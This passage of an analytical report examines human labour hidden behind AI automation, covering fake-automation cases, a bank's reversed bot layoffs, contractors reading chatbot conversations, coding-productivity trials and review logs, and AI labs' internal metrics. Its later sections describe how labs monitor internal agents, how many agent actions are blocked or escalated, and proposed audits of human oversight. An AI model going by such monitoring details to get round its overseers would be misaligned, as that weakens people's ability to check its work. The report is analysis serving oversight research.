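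A restaurant owner who bought Presto's system might reasonably have cared only that the restaurant's own staff no longer had to take orders. An investor needed to know about the workers abroad, because their cost grows with every order. A disclosure can therefore be adequate for one audience and mislead another.

Amazon disputed a similar account of Just Walk Out, its system of cameras and sensors that lets shoppers leave a shop without stopping at a till. The Information reported that about 1,000 people in India worked on the system, and that in 2022 they had to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales. Amazon said the staff mainly labelled video to improve the system and checked only the small share of visits in which it could not determine the purchases with confidence.

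The amount of work would change differently under the two accounts, because checks on receipts grow with the number of shoppers, while labelling can shrink once the system has learned enough. But one person might do both with the same video. Amazon's record of how many receipts changed after a person looked at them would help settle the matter.

The claim that Builder.ai's AI assistant, Natasha, was really 700 engineers in India went beyond the evidence. It appeared in social media posts after the London company, which sold app development with Natasha's help, collapsed in May 2025. Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, interviewed former employees and rejected the claim. They said the company did use hundreds of developers, but to build customers' apps in the ordinary way, while a separate, smaller team worked on a real code generator that used commercial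 language models.

The Wall Street Journal had already reported in 2019 that the company, then called Engineer.ai, exaggerated how much of its work was automated. Employing many people is different from passing their work off as a machine's, so an auditor has to establish what customers believed they were buying as well as how many people the company used.

### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

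In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union challenged the cuts before Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank reversed the decision, apologised, and admitted that the jobs had not been redundant.

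The bank's own figure might have raised doubts earlier. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week supply 1,710 hours, or about 51 minutes for each of 2,000 calls. Unless the calls were unusually long, or the bank expected savings elsewhere, 2,000 fewer calls could not free up 45 people.

A call that a bot has "handled" may also have moved work to the customer. Companies commonly count a call as handled if it ends without reaching a member of staff, even if the caller gave up in frustration. Suppose 1,000 people phone a bank in a week, and staff used to spend six minutes on each call, or 100 hours in all. A bot now answers first, and 600 of the calls end without reaching a person. The bot has helped 350 of those callers, but another 100 phone back and insist on speaking to somebody, 100 go to a branch, and 50 give up.

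According to the bot's log, it handled 60 per cent of calls, but it solved only 35 per cent of the problems. Staff now take 500 phone calls, which last ten minutes each because the easy ones have gone, for a total of about 83 hours. Branch visits, also ten minutes each, take another 17 hours. Staff work as many hours as before, so the relocation ratio is 1 even without counting customers' time. If each caller spent three minutes with the bot, the 650 it didn't help also lost more than 32 hours in total.

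None of this shows that Commonwealth Bank's customers were phoning back. Calls to a bank can rise for many reasons, and the bank's admission was only about whether it still needed the 45 people. The case is strong evidence that the bank was wrong to forecast that the work would end, but weak evidence of where the work came from. It came to light only because the workers had a union that could contest the bank's reasoning, and customers who spend an evening dealing with a bot have no equivalent.

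### The people who read ChatGPT conversations

The leaked documents behind Cox's September 2026 report, which showed that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, also describe the reviewers' job. OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors. A reviewer opens a real conversation, summarises what the user wanted, then rates several answers from ChatGPT on a scale of one to seven and criticises them. Reviewers are instructed to discourage flattery and claims to human experience. One reviewer said the job pays more than $50 an hour, and that the guidelines change often and sometimes contradict each other.

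Reviewers can't see usernames, but some tasks come with a summary of what the user has asked about before, which may include where the person lives. OpenAI told Cox that a model called Privacy Filter first removes personal information from conversations, and acknowledged that the filter can miss some. When Cox asked whether the company had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, it did not answer directly. After publication, it pointed to a page on its website where it states that people may review content to "improve model performance". The setting that allows this is on by default for individual subscribers and off for business customers, and switching it off does not protect earlier conversations.

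A user could easily have formed a different impression from OpenAI's post about its long-term privacy plans, which had described a future in which only serious misuse would ever reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". That passage was about safety checks, not model improvement, but few readers would think to ask about model improvement.

Whether this counts as shadow review depends on how far a web page counts as notice to users. Other companies do the same kind of work but notify users differently. Anthropic told Cox that it reviews conversations only from users who have opted in, and Google discloses its human review more openly. Fortune (2025) called the practice common in the industry in its coverage of earlier reports about Meta's contractors.

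The leak is better evidence of secrecy than of dependency. The contractors work on past conversations, so ChatGPT would keep answering as it does now if they all stopped, though later models might flatter users more. Nor do the contractors mainly check facts. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that they flag only obvious mistakes, which suggests that at least one other team grades accuracy. Five hundred people working 20 hours a week would also spend only about two seconds a year on each of ChatGPT's 900 million users.

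### From known cases to a frequency

Nate, Presto and the other known cases don't show how common fake automation is, because cases become known for reasons other than being typical. Prosecutors charge founders who have raised money on false claims, and reporters write about couriers closing car doors because it is funny. Few people would investigate a shopping app whose automation works, or leak the news that a bank's bot eliminated a job as planned.

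The number of known cases is roughly the number of real ones multiplied by the chance that any one of them comes to light. If ten are known and one in five is exposed, there are about 50 real cases, but if one in 200 is exposed, there are about 2,000. It is impossible to tell from the cases alone which estimate is closer, and the chance of exposure surely differs between kinds of work. Contractors can copy an instruction manual and investors can complain to a regulator, but customers who do unpaid work leave no documents behind. The known cases may also include one that isn't real, as Builder.ai shows.

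An official request does not guarantee an answer either. Markey wrote as an individual senator, without a subpoena, so the companies could leave questions unanswered. Peña's admission about the Philippines came under direct questioning in public. Legal proceedings reveal more, because a prosecutor can demand a company's internal records, but they cover a narrower range of conduct. American financial regulators acted against Presto because it had misled investors. A private company that told its investors the truth and its customers nothing might never attract their attention.

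Markey wrote to major operators whether or not anyone had accused them of anything, so his inquiry avoids one kind of selection bias. All seven said they used remote staff. This shows how common human involvement is in one industry in one country, but not how much work the staff do. Markey has announced a bill that would include reporting requirements, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). If those requirements covered how often remote staff intervene, they would supply the missing figure, even for companies with a reason to withhold it.

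## Experiments and work logs on review and cleanup

Randomised trials and log studies are better evidence of how people divide their time on an ordinary working day than lawsuits and leaks, which expose unusual cases. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance which tasks people may do with AI and compare how long the tasks take. In a log study, researchers use records that software keeps automatically, such as who changed a file and who approved the change.

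Most of this research is about programming, partly because programmers' tools keep unusually complete records. A programmer saves changes in units called commits and bundles them into a pull request, a proposal to add them to a project. Somebody else usually reviews the proposal, may ask for corrections, and merges it if satisfied. When AI writes the first draft, these records can show whether people review more, and who does the extra reviewing.

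### Timing the same task with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, run by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Anyone can read the code of such projects and propose changes. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

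The participants expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20 per cent. But the tasks on which they could use AI took 19 per cent longer. The study had few participants, so the estimate is rough, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent.

Most of the programmers recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds. Discarding faulty recordings left 84 hours from 74 tasks. With AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it, reading its output and doing nothing visible on screen. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9 per cent of their time, and waiting took 4 per cent. On these figures, a task that would have taken two hours without AI took about two hours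 and 23 minutes with it, including 13 minutes of review and cleanup and six of waiting. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and more than half of them said they often had to make major changes to its code.

Total time rose, and the programmers who used the AI did the extra checking themselves. An auditor who counted only the time they spent writing code would have seen a saving. The trial may also have missed some work, because it timed the programmer who wrote each change but not the colleague who reviewed it. Programmers spent an average of 15 minutes on corrections after review when they could use AI and nine minutes when they could not, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

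The programmers misjudged their own speed, which suggests that people who can describe the work they did with AI may still be badly wrong about how much time it saved or added. Tahlia Kirk's estimate of the time her team at Accenture spent on complaints may be wrong in the same way.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original programmers returned, and their tasks now took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). For the 47 new recruits, the saving was 4 per cent (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero effect. METR still thinks that AI probably sped these programmers up, and by more than the figures suggest, because people who expected the most from AI stayed away. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held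 back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others.

The second trial had another problem that matters more for finding hidden labour. Some participants used agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, and did unrelated work while they waited, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken. If a programmer supervises three agents for an hour, a timesheet can't show how much of the hour belongs to each.

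Surveys avoid this problem, but they rely on people's guesses. In a separate survey by METR (2026), technical workers' median estimate of the change in their speed was three times, and they put the change in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

### A company that doubled its output

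If programmers produce drafts faster, their colleagues have more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company gave the researchers its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

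The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI. AI may not account for all of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers with co-workers in the same month, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5.

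The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The table starts from 100 pull requests before the mandate, scales them by that growth in volume, and applies the shares that He and colleagues report. It assumes that the earlier shares hold for early 2025.

| Pull requests | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
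| All | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, and each reviewer handled about twice as many, so the company's own engineers absorbed some of the extra checking. They mostly approved the additional changes without comment, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. AI tools took over much of the remaining checking, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

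The log records the number of reviews but not the time spent on them, and an approval without comment might follow ten minutes of careful reading or none. If a review with comments took half an hour and a silent approval took five minutes, total human review time would have risen from about 24 hours to 45, while the time per pull request would have fallen from 14 minutes to less than nine. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so review time per line would have fallen even more.

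Quality did not obviously drop with less checking. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these signals can miss defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Some of the missing reviews may have been a formality, in which case that work has ended. It is also possible that the company will have to do the cleanup later.

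None of this would have been visible in the company's target or its payroll, because merged pull requests doubled as intended and the reviewers were employees before and after. Developers' hours also seem to have risen a little. They were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of activity outside working hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent.

### Who reviews for open-source projects

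The people who check contributions to open-source projects are called maintainers. Many are volunteers, so they don't appear on any payroll an auditor could inspect.

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied Microsoft-owned projects hosted on GitHub between July 2020 and July 2022. In June 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft also owns, released an early version of its AI assistant Copilot. This version officially supported only five programming languages, so the researchers could compare projects in those languages with projects in others.

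After Copilot arrived, the least active quarter of contributors made 43.5 per cent more commits and submitted 17.7 per cent more pull requests. The most active quarter, the core contributors, reviewed 6.5 per cent more pull requests and made 19 per cent fewer commits of their own. Contributors also had to revise their submitted pull requests 2.4 per cent more. So total review work rose, and the most experienced people did the extra reviewing.

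The explanation that reviewing crowded out the core contributors' own programming fits less well. Xu and colleagues calculate that each core contributor did about ten more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. For reviewing alone to explain the fall, each extra review would have had to take as much time as about 16 commits. Something else probably contributed, and the researchers could not see which individuals were using Copilot. Their data also date from when Copilot suggested code as a person typed, well before agents could write a whole pull request.

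Maintainers can now hand part of the reviewing to AI. A later paper, *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026), compared 689 maintainers who began to use GitHub's Copilot Reviewer in 2025 with 1,902 who did not. Those with the tool then reviewed about 10 per cent more pull requests, with 14 per cent more comments on each. Contributors had responded to the tool by submitting more. People sent a burst of pull requests in the first month and then fewer than in the comparison group, but submissions from bots (accounts that propose routine changes automatically) kept rising.

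Human submissions that Copilot had reviewed were merged slightly faster than those it had not, while bots' submissions took longer. So the tool seems to have made some checks quicker without reducing the maintainers' total workload. But maintainers chose whether to use it, and those expecting a busy period may have been the most likely to start.

Other projects have checked less. *On Autopilot?*, an early-2026 study of open-source projects, found that when a person wrote a pull request with AI, project members usually closed it without explicit review. AI-assisted changes from people with little stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. There is no visible sign that anyone did the extra checking in these cases, so it did not become more work for maintainers.

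*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traced the same change in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that share stayed steady from early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when every contributor was given equal weight, which suggests that a small number of very productive people caused it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent. But other people had reviewed only about half of this group's work in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so some of the difference comes from who chooses to run a fleet.

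Studies also disagree about whether AI-written code needs more review per change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people did 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At He and colleagues' company the number of rounds was the same, but AI-written changes attracted about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after a person started reviewing. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, which removes differences between careful and careless programmers. However, the merge times include hours when nobody was looking at the change.

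### From commits to releases

Review is one of several human steps between a draft and a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of which AI tools they used. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits by 40 per cent. The cumulative increase reached 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with agents that work by themselves. Yet the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent, and releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, by 30 per cent.

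The economists explain this with a weak-link model, in which the scarcest input holds back the rest. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, where zero would be the Leontief case. A standard production function shows roughly what 0.25 implies. If coding and other human effort both start at 1 and have equal weight, then:

output = (½ × coding⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³) to the power of −⅓

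If coding rises by 180 per cent, to 2.8 times its starting level, and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. Even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the increase in releases that Demirer and colleagues observed.

Their figures also imply that each release now follows more than twice as many commits as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 = 2.15). Somebody may have had to test, combine or throw away the extra code. GitHub's records don't show who did this work or for how long, so the study can't establish whether total human hours rose. Some of the code may also have had little value. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, makes a related point about Anthropic's counts of its own merged code, since coding is only part of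 a researcher's job.

### From approving to watching

People can also check an agent while it works. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In early 2026 it asked for permission before each action by default, though users could let it approve its own actions. In February Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which used the product's records to examine how people supervise it.

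New users let Claude run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder. Blockchain News reports that the figure was above 40 per cent among people who had used Claude for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work Claude does before handing back to the user.

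This is a rare direct observation of approval giving way to monitoring. Suppose a session has 100 turns of ten actions each. A user who approves every action and interrupts five times leaves a record of 1,005 human-in-the-loop events. A user who lets Claude approve its own actions and interrupts nine times leaves a record of nine. The second count is more than 99 per cent lower, but the second user may have watched the screen just as closely. An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment, but a turn without one doesn't show whether the user was reading every line or was away from the screen.

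The Decoder considered the rise in interruptions small, and even experienced users let more than nine turns in ten run to the end. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early, so the figures don't prove that experience changed users' habits. The original study, as reposted by The Greek Courier, adds that part of the shift may come from users changing the default setting to suit their preferences.

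In August 2026 Anthropic changed that default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97 per cent of permission requests, and that on most plans Claude would now work without asking for each approval. An auditor who compared July's approvals with September's might conclude that people had stopped supervising the agent, when Anthropic had changed a setting. But if users had been approving requests out of habit, July's count had overstated how much they checked.

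Anthropic also reports that business users in auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests. This is weak evidence about productivity, because Anthropic sells the product and did not assign users to the mode at random. But if the figure is roughly right, removing one kind of check gives reviewers about 25 per cent more pull requests to review.

### Reviewing academic papers

Academic publishing has a similar problem because journals and conferences rely on researchers to review one another's papers, usually without pay, while AI makes papers quicker to write. Xu, Medappa and Tunc report in their survey of the research that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received more than 23,000 submissions and that its organisers used AI to produce reviews within a day.

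Two studies measure how AI changes peer reviewers' judgements. Latona and colleagues found that reviewers who used AI tended to give higher scores, which could tip borderline papers towards acceptance. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers differed less from one another than human reviewers did, and that authors could raise their scores by having AI rewrite a paper superficially. If editors ask people to check the AI's reviews, the human work will return as a second layer of review. If editors trust the scores instead, readers may have to find the weak papers themselves. Neither finding shows how many hours reviewers saved or where those hours went. For programming, work logs can at least partly show both.

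### What the logs leave out

The largest gap in the logs is that they don't record how closely people are paying attention. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That time with the program open could include five hours of concentrated checking or fifteen, and only screen recordings like METR's, or an observer in the room, would show which.

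Logs also miss help that people give informally. An engineer may explain to a colleague, across a desk or in a private message, why an AI-written change will break the billing system, and the correction will be logged under the colleague's name. Logs also sometimes record AI work as human work. Xu, Medappa and Tunc classify contributors by account type and can't tell how much the person behind a human account used AI, so a "human" reviewer may have pasted in comments that a chatbot wrote. Brazilian workers similarly used ChatGPT to classify posts for Meta.

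A company's records also leave out work done outside the company. In January 2026 the maintainers of cURL, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws, after AI-generated reports had taken up much of their time and yielded little of use. Senders could produce a report in minutes, but the maintainers had to work out whether the flaw was real. The time they spent checking would not appear in the records of the senders or of the companies whose models the senders used.

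Rising output makes all these gaps harder to notice. Suppose a team works 1,600 hours a month and completes 100 changes, each of which takes 12 hours to write and four to review. AI then cuts the writing time to four hours per change, so the team completes 200 changes in the same 1,600 hours. Output per person has doubled, but each change still needs four hours of human review, so review now takes half the team's time instead of a quarter. No work has moved, because writing time fell and review time per change stayed the same, but the team now depends on its reviewers for twice as many changes.

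Now suppose that AI-written code is harder to check, and review takes six hours a change. The team completes 160 changes, and its manager can still report a 60 per cent increase in output. An auditor who counted only writing would see eight hours saved on each change and miss the two hours added to review. The relocation ratio is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25.

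## What AI laboratories measure about their own staff

Few organisations have better records of people working with AI than the laboratories that build it. Their researchers use new models before the public does, and much of their work is recorded in code, chat messages and the logs of AI agents. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures from these records to show how much AI was speeding up its own development. The figures also give some idea of whether AI has ended human work in a laboratory or moved it somewhere less visible, though neither company was looking for hidden labour.

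### Agent workdays at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As evidence, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, its agents had run for fewer total hours than its people worked.

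The figure measures running time, so it doesn't show how much the agents achieved or how much time they saved. If a researcher works for eight hours while three agents run for slightly longer, the ratio is about 3.1. If she also leaves them running overnight, the ratio could double without shortening her day. Use of agents varied widely. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, and the heaviest users more than $7,000.

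OpenAI also counted how often people had to step in. Between January and July, they did so at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. The driverless-vehicle companies had withheld comparable figures from Senator Markey.

Interventions may account for only a small part of the human time. Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks that would each take a person six hours. The agents complete 70, but 40 of those each need a 15-minute intervention, so people spend ten hours intervening. If researchers do the 30 failed tasks themselves, they spend another 180 hours. OpenAI also published success rates, but not the time people spent on failed tasks, on writing instructions or on checking results.

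### A help channel that went quiet

The same report includes a rare attempt by a company to check whether human work had moved. OpenAI's researchers post in an internal chat channel when they need technical support from other teams, and the number of posts has fallen. Staff say agents are good at solving problems with the company's research systems. Researchers could instead have started asking for help elsewhere, but OpenAI says that "to our knowledge" the questions had not shifted to another support channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers noticed attendance falling, and one stopped holding them and used the time to improve its systems.

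The fall probably reflects less need for help from support staff. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, so researchers had not run out of things to ask about. The team that gave up its office hours took on a different task.

The check covers only other support channels, though, and OpenAI gives no figures for them. Its graph counts new posts, so it would miss questions asked in replies to old ones. Like the programmers' logs, it also leaves out informal help. An Anthropic employee described such help as a "gift economy of small favors", such as getting a colleague's script to run, and said that Claude now does many of them. This account supports OpenAI's view that agents have taken over some of this work, but it also shows how much help never went through a channel.

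The check would also miss work that moved to the researchers. Suppose the channel gets 40 fewer questions a day, and each used to take a support engineer 15 minutes. The support teams save ten hours a day. If researchers now spend five minutes longer on each problem with an agent than they did asking for help, they lose three hours and 20 minutes a day, and the relocation ratio is a third. If they spend 15 minutes longer, the ratio is 1.

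OpenAI had much better evidence about shifts in computing power. On 7 August it put security restrictions on its new model, Astra. In the following week, the processor allocation for models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the loss. This is in effect a relocation ratio of 0.85 for computing. OpenAI could calculate it because it tracks which workloads use its processors, but it published no comparable account of its researchers' hours.

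### Code, review and the work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

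Engineers now direct and review much of the code they would once have typed, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a new bottleneck. It cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster it became. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would go about 1.8 times as fast. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Claude as they would have without AI. An eightfold speed-up in writing code would produce that gain only if writing code had taken 86 per cent of their time.

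Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. By August its staff's research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to the company's risk report, as cited in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Staff may have counted work they would not otherwise have done, or overestimated their speed, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

Claude has also taken over some of the checking, with an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the test shows that Claude can add to human review, but not that it could replace it. Anthropic didn't publish how many hours people spend reviewing.

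In September Anthropic added a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It rates research and development work on a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to AI working without any human. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work Claude "leads" rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent by August, and that the share on which it at least "collaborates" was more than 90 per cent. No area had reached full autonomy.

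By definition, people still have plenty to do when Claude "leads" a task, although the word sounds as though they have largely dropped out. Claude completes most of the task from a general request, while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs", in the wording quoted by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Like a count of human-in-the-loop events, the index doesn't measure how long the human's work takes.

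Anthropic's models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so they could only rate what those records contained. If an engineer quietly fixes Claude's analysis before sharing it, the messages may make it look as if Claude led the whole task. Human raters using the same records would have the same problem, but they could ask the engineer.

Anthropic also disclosed how many cases people check after its agents have acted. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that each week an automated system flags around 100,000 records of their activity for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. At half an hour each, those cases would take people 25 hours a week.

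The rest of the monitoring may also create human work. In August another system blocked about 21,000 of the more than one billion agent decisions that Anthropic analysed, or about one in 47,000. If engineers spent five minutes dealing with the consequences of each block, the total would be nearly 1,800 hours. They may not have done so, since an agent can often try something else, but the count of 50 escalated cases a week would not include any time they did spend.

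### Metrics that could detect relocated work

Six months before OpenAI's report, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and whether people can still oversee it. Five of them would also help an auditor look for relocated labour.

The most useful measure is how researchers spend their time. Software would classify what is on a researcher's screen as, for example, writing code, analysing results, instructing an AI assistant or reviewing its output. This would show whether researchers now spend the time they save on writing code checking it instead, and whether people who no longer ask for technical help spend longer solving problems with an agent. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, the software would miss mental effort and anything that happens away from the screen.

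They suggest reporting the results as percentages, which would hide longer hours. If review rises from 10 per cent of a 40-hour week to 20 per cent of a 50-hour week, the percentage doubles but review time rises from four hours to ten, so an auditor would also need the total hours.

Staff surveys can find work that leaves no trace on a screen. Chan and colleagues propose asking researchers how many hours AI saves them on each kind of task, and how their daily work has changed. The second question is more likely to uncover relocated work. Somebody might answer that they now spend their mornings reading agents' logs, which an estimate of hours saved on existing tasks would leave out. People may also stop mentioning an automated task once they no longer consider it part of their job.

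In what the paper calls an oversight effectiveness retrospective, a company would randomly sample AI-generated outputs, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. It would record whether a person had reviewed each one, what defects turned up, and whether anyone found them during review, before release or afterwards. Defects found after release are a sign of cleanup work. They would supply the share of wrong outputs in the earlier relocation ratio formula, but the company would still have to record how long repairs took and who made them. The retrospective would miss defects that nobody notices, and Chan and colleagues add that existing checks may catch human mistakes better than AI ones.

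Headcount is easy to collect but easy to misread. It covers researchers by team and seniority, but not staff who build products or work in business, operations, marketing or law. Like the manufacturers' payrolls, it would fall if a laboratory replaced staff with contractors. Chan and colleagues also warn that headcount may stay high or rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable at the steps AI can't do.

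The last of the five, capital share, is the percentage of a laboratory's research spending that goes on computing. It should rise as AI replaces paid labour. Because the total includes all research spending, it could cover contractors whom a headcount misses. If a laboratory's research spending is $80 million on computing and $20 million on staff, halving its staff costs raises its capital share from 80% to about 89%.

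| What happens to the work | Computing ($m) | Staff ($m) | Contractors ($m) | Capital share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the cut | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| It ends | 80 | 10 | 0 | 89% |
| It moves to contractors at the same cost | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| It moves to contractors at half the cost | 80 | 10 | 5 | 84% |

The metric correctly shows no change if contractors cost as much as the staff they replace. If they cost less, the measured share rises as though AI had done part of the work. The share would also be too high if the laboratory recorded human review bought through a cloud provider as computing, and it would rise if the laboratory trained a larger model, even if its dependence on people had not changed.

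Chan and colleagues list generating and collecting datasets among the activities of AI research, but never mention the contractors and data workers who do much of it, and none of the metrics counts them separately. A footnote comes closest to including them. It describes Trammell's "network-adjusted" capital share, which would measure how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. That would cover an annotator in Nairobi and the people who make the processors. An auditor would need figures from every supplier to calculate it.

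### Asking people to explain what they approved

None of these measures shows whether the person who approved a piece of AI work understood it. *Comprehension Audits*, published in October 2026, argues that OpenAI's intervention rate comes closest, but a researcher may step in because a result looks wrong without having read the code behind it. The paper proposes testing people's understanding directly.

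An independent auditor would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the team. The auditor would then call in the people responsible at short notice and question them for up to about 90 minutes. They could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. Each important aspect would need an adequate explanation from at least one of them. If they failed, the laboratory would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the work until they could show that they understood it, though nobody would face disciplinary action.

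In an invented example from the paper, a team explains the design of a program that ranks experimental models and passes the best one to other teams. The team has reviewed every change to the code, and its leader says the program excludes runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague finds that the program instead gives those runs average scores for the missing tests, so an unfinished run could rank first.

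Auditors could check only a sample. If a share f of all work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Auditors would need 17 audits for a 99 per cent chance if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if one piece in 20 would. The paper estimates that a pilot of 22 audits, which nobody has run yet, would need about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from laboratory staff.

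These audits would show what logs can't, which is whom a laboratory would need when a system fails, because those are the people who can answer the questions. But a laboratory could pass and still find them hard to replace. A team would pass even if only one person understood a component, like the insurer whose only server engineer happened to be at work that day. The audit would expose the problem only after that person left, when their successors would have about two months to learn an important system.

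An auditor could use the same meeting to look for relocated labour. The paper counts adding a new dataset as a piece of research, so the auditor could ask who labelled it and how. But the people at the meeting would be from the laboratory's team and might know only that a supplier had delivered the labels.

The paper's analysis of public AI projects found that people rarely reviewed changes from the most prolific accounts. It also measured how much reviewers wrote. In early 2024 they left about four comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 they left about 1.8 on changes with no trace of AI and 1.4 on changes with some trace. Over the same period the typical regular contributor came to submit 2.8 times as much code. These figures imply that reviewers wrote about as many comments per contributor as before, or up to 30 per cent more, but spread them over far more code.

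This calculation is rough because the two figures cover different sets of changes, and the line count includes automatically generated files, which nobody would normally comment on. But the calculation suggests that reviewers in these projects are falling behind the volume of code more than they are being relieved of work. Some checking has probably stopped. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted in the paper, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

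### What the laboratories divide by

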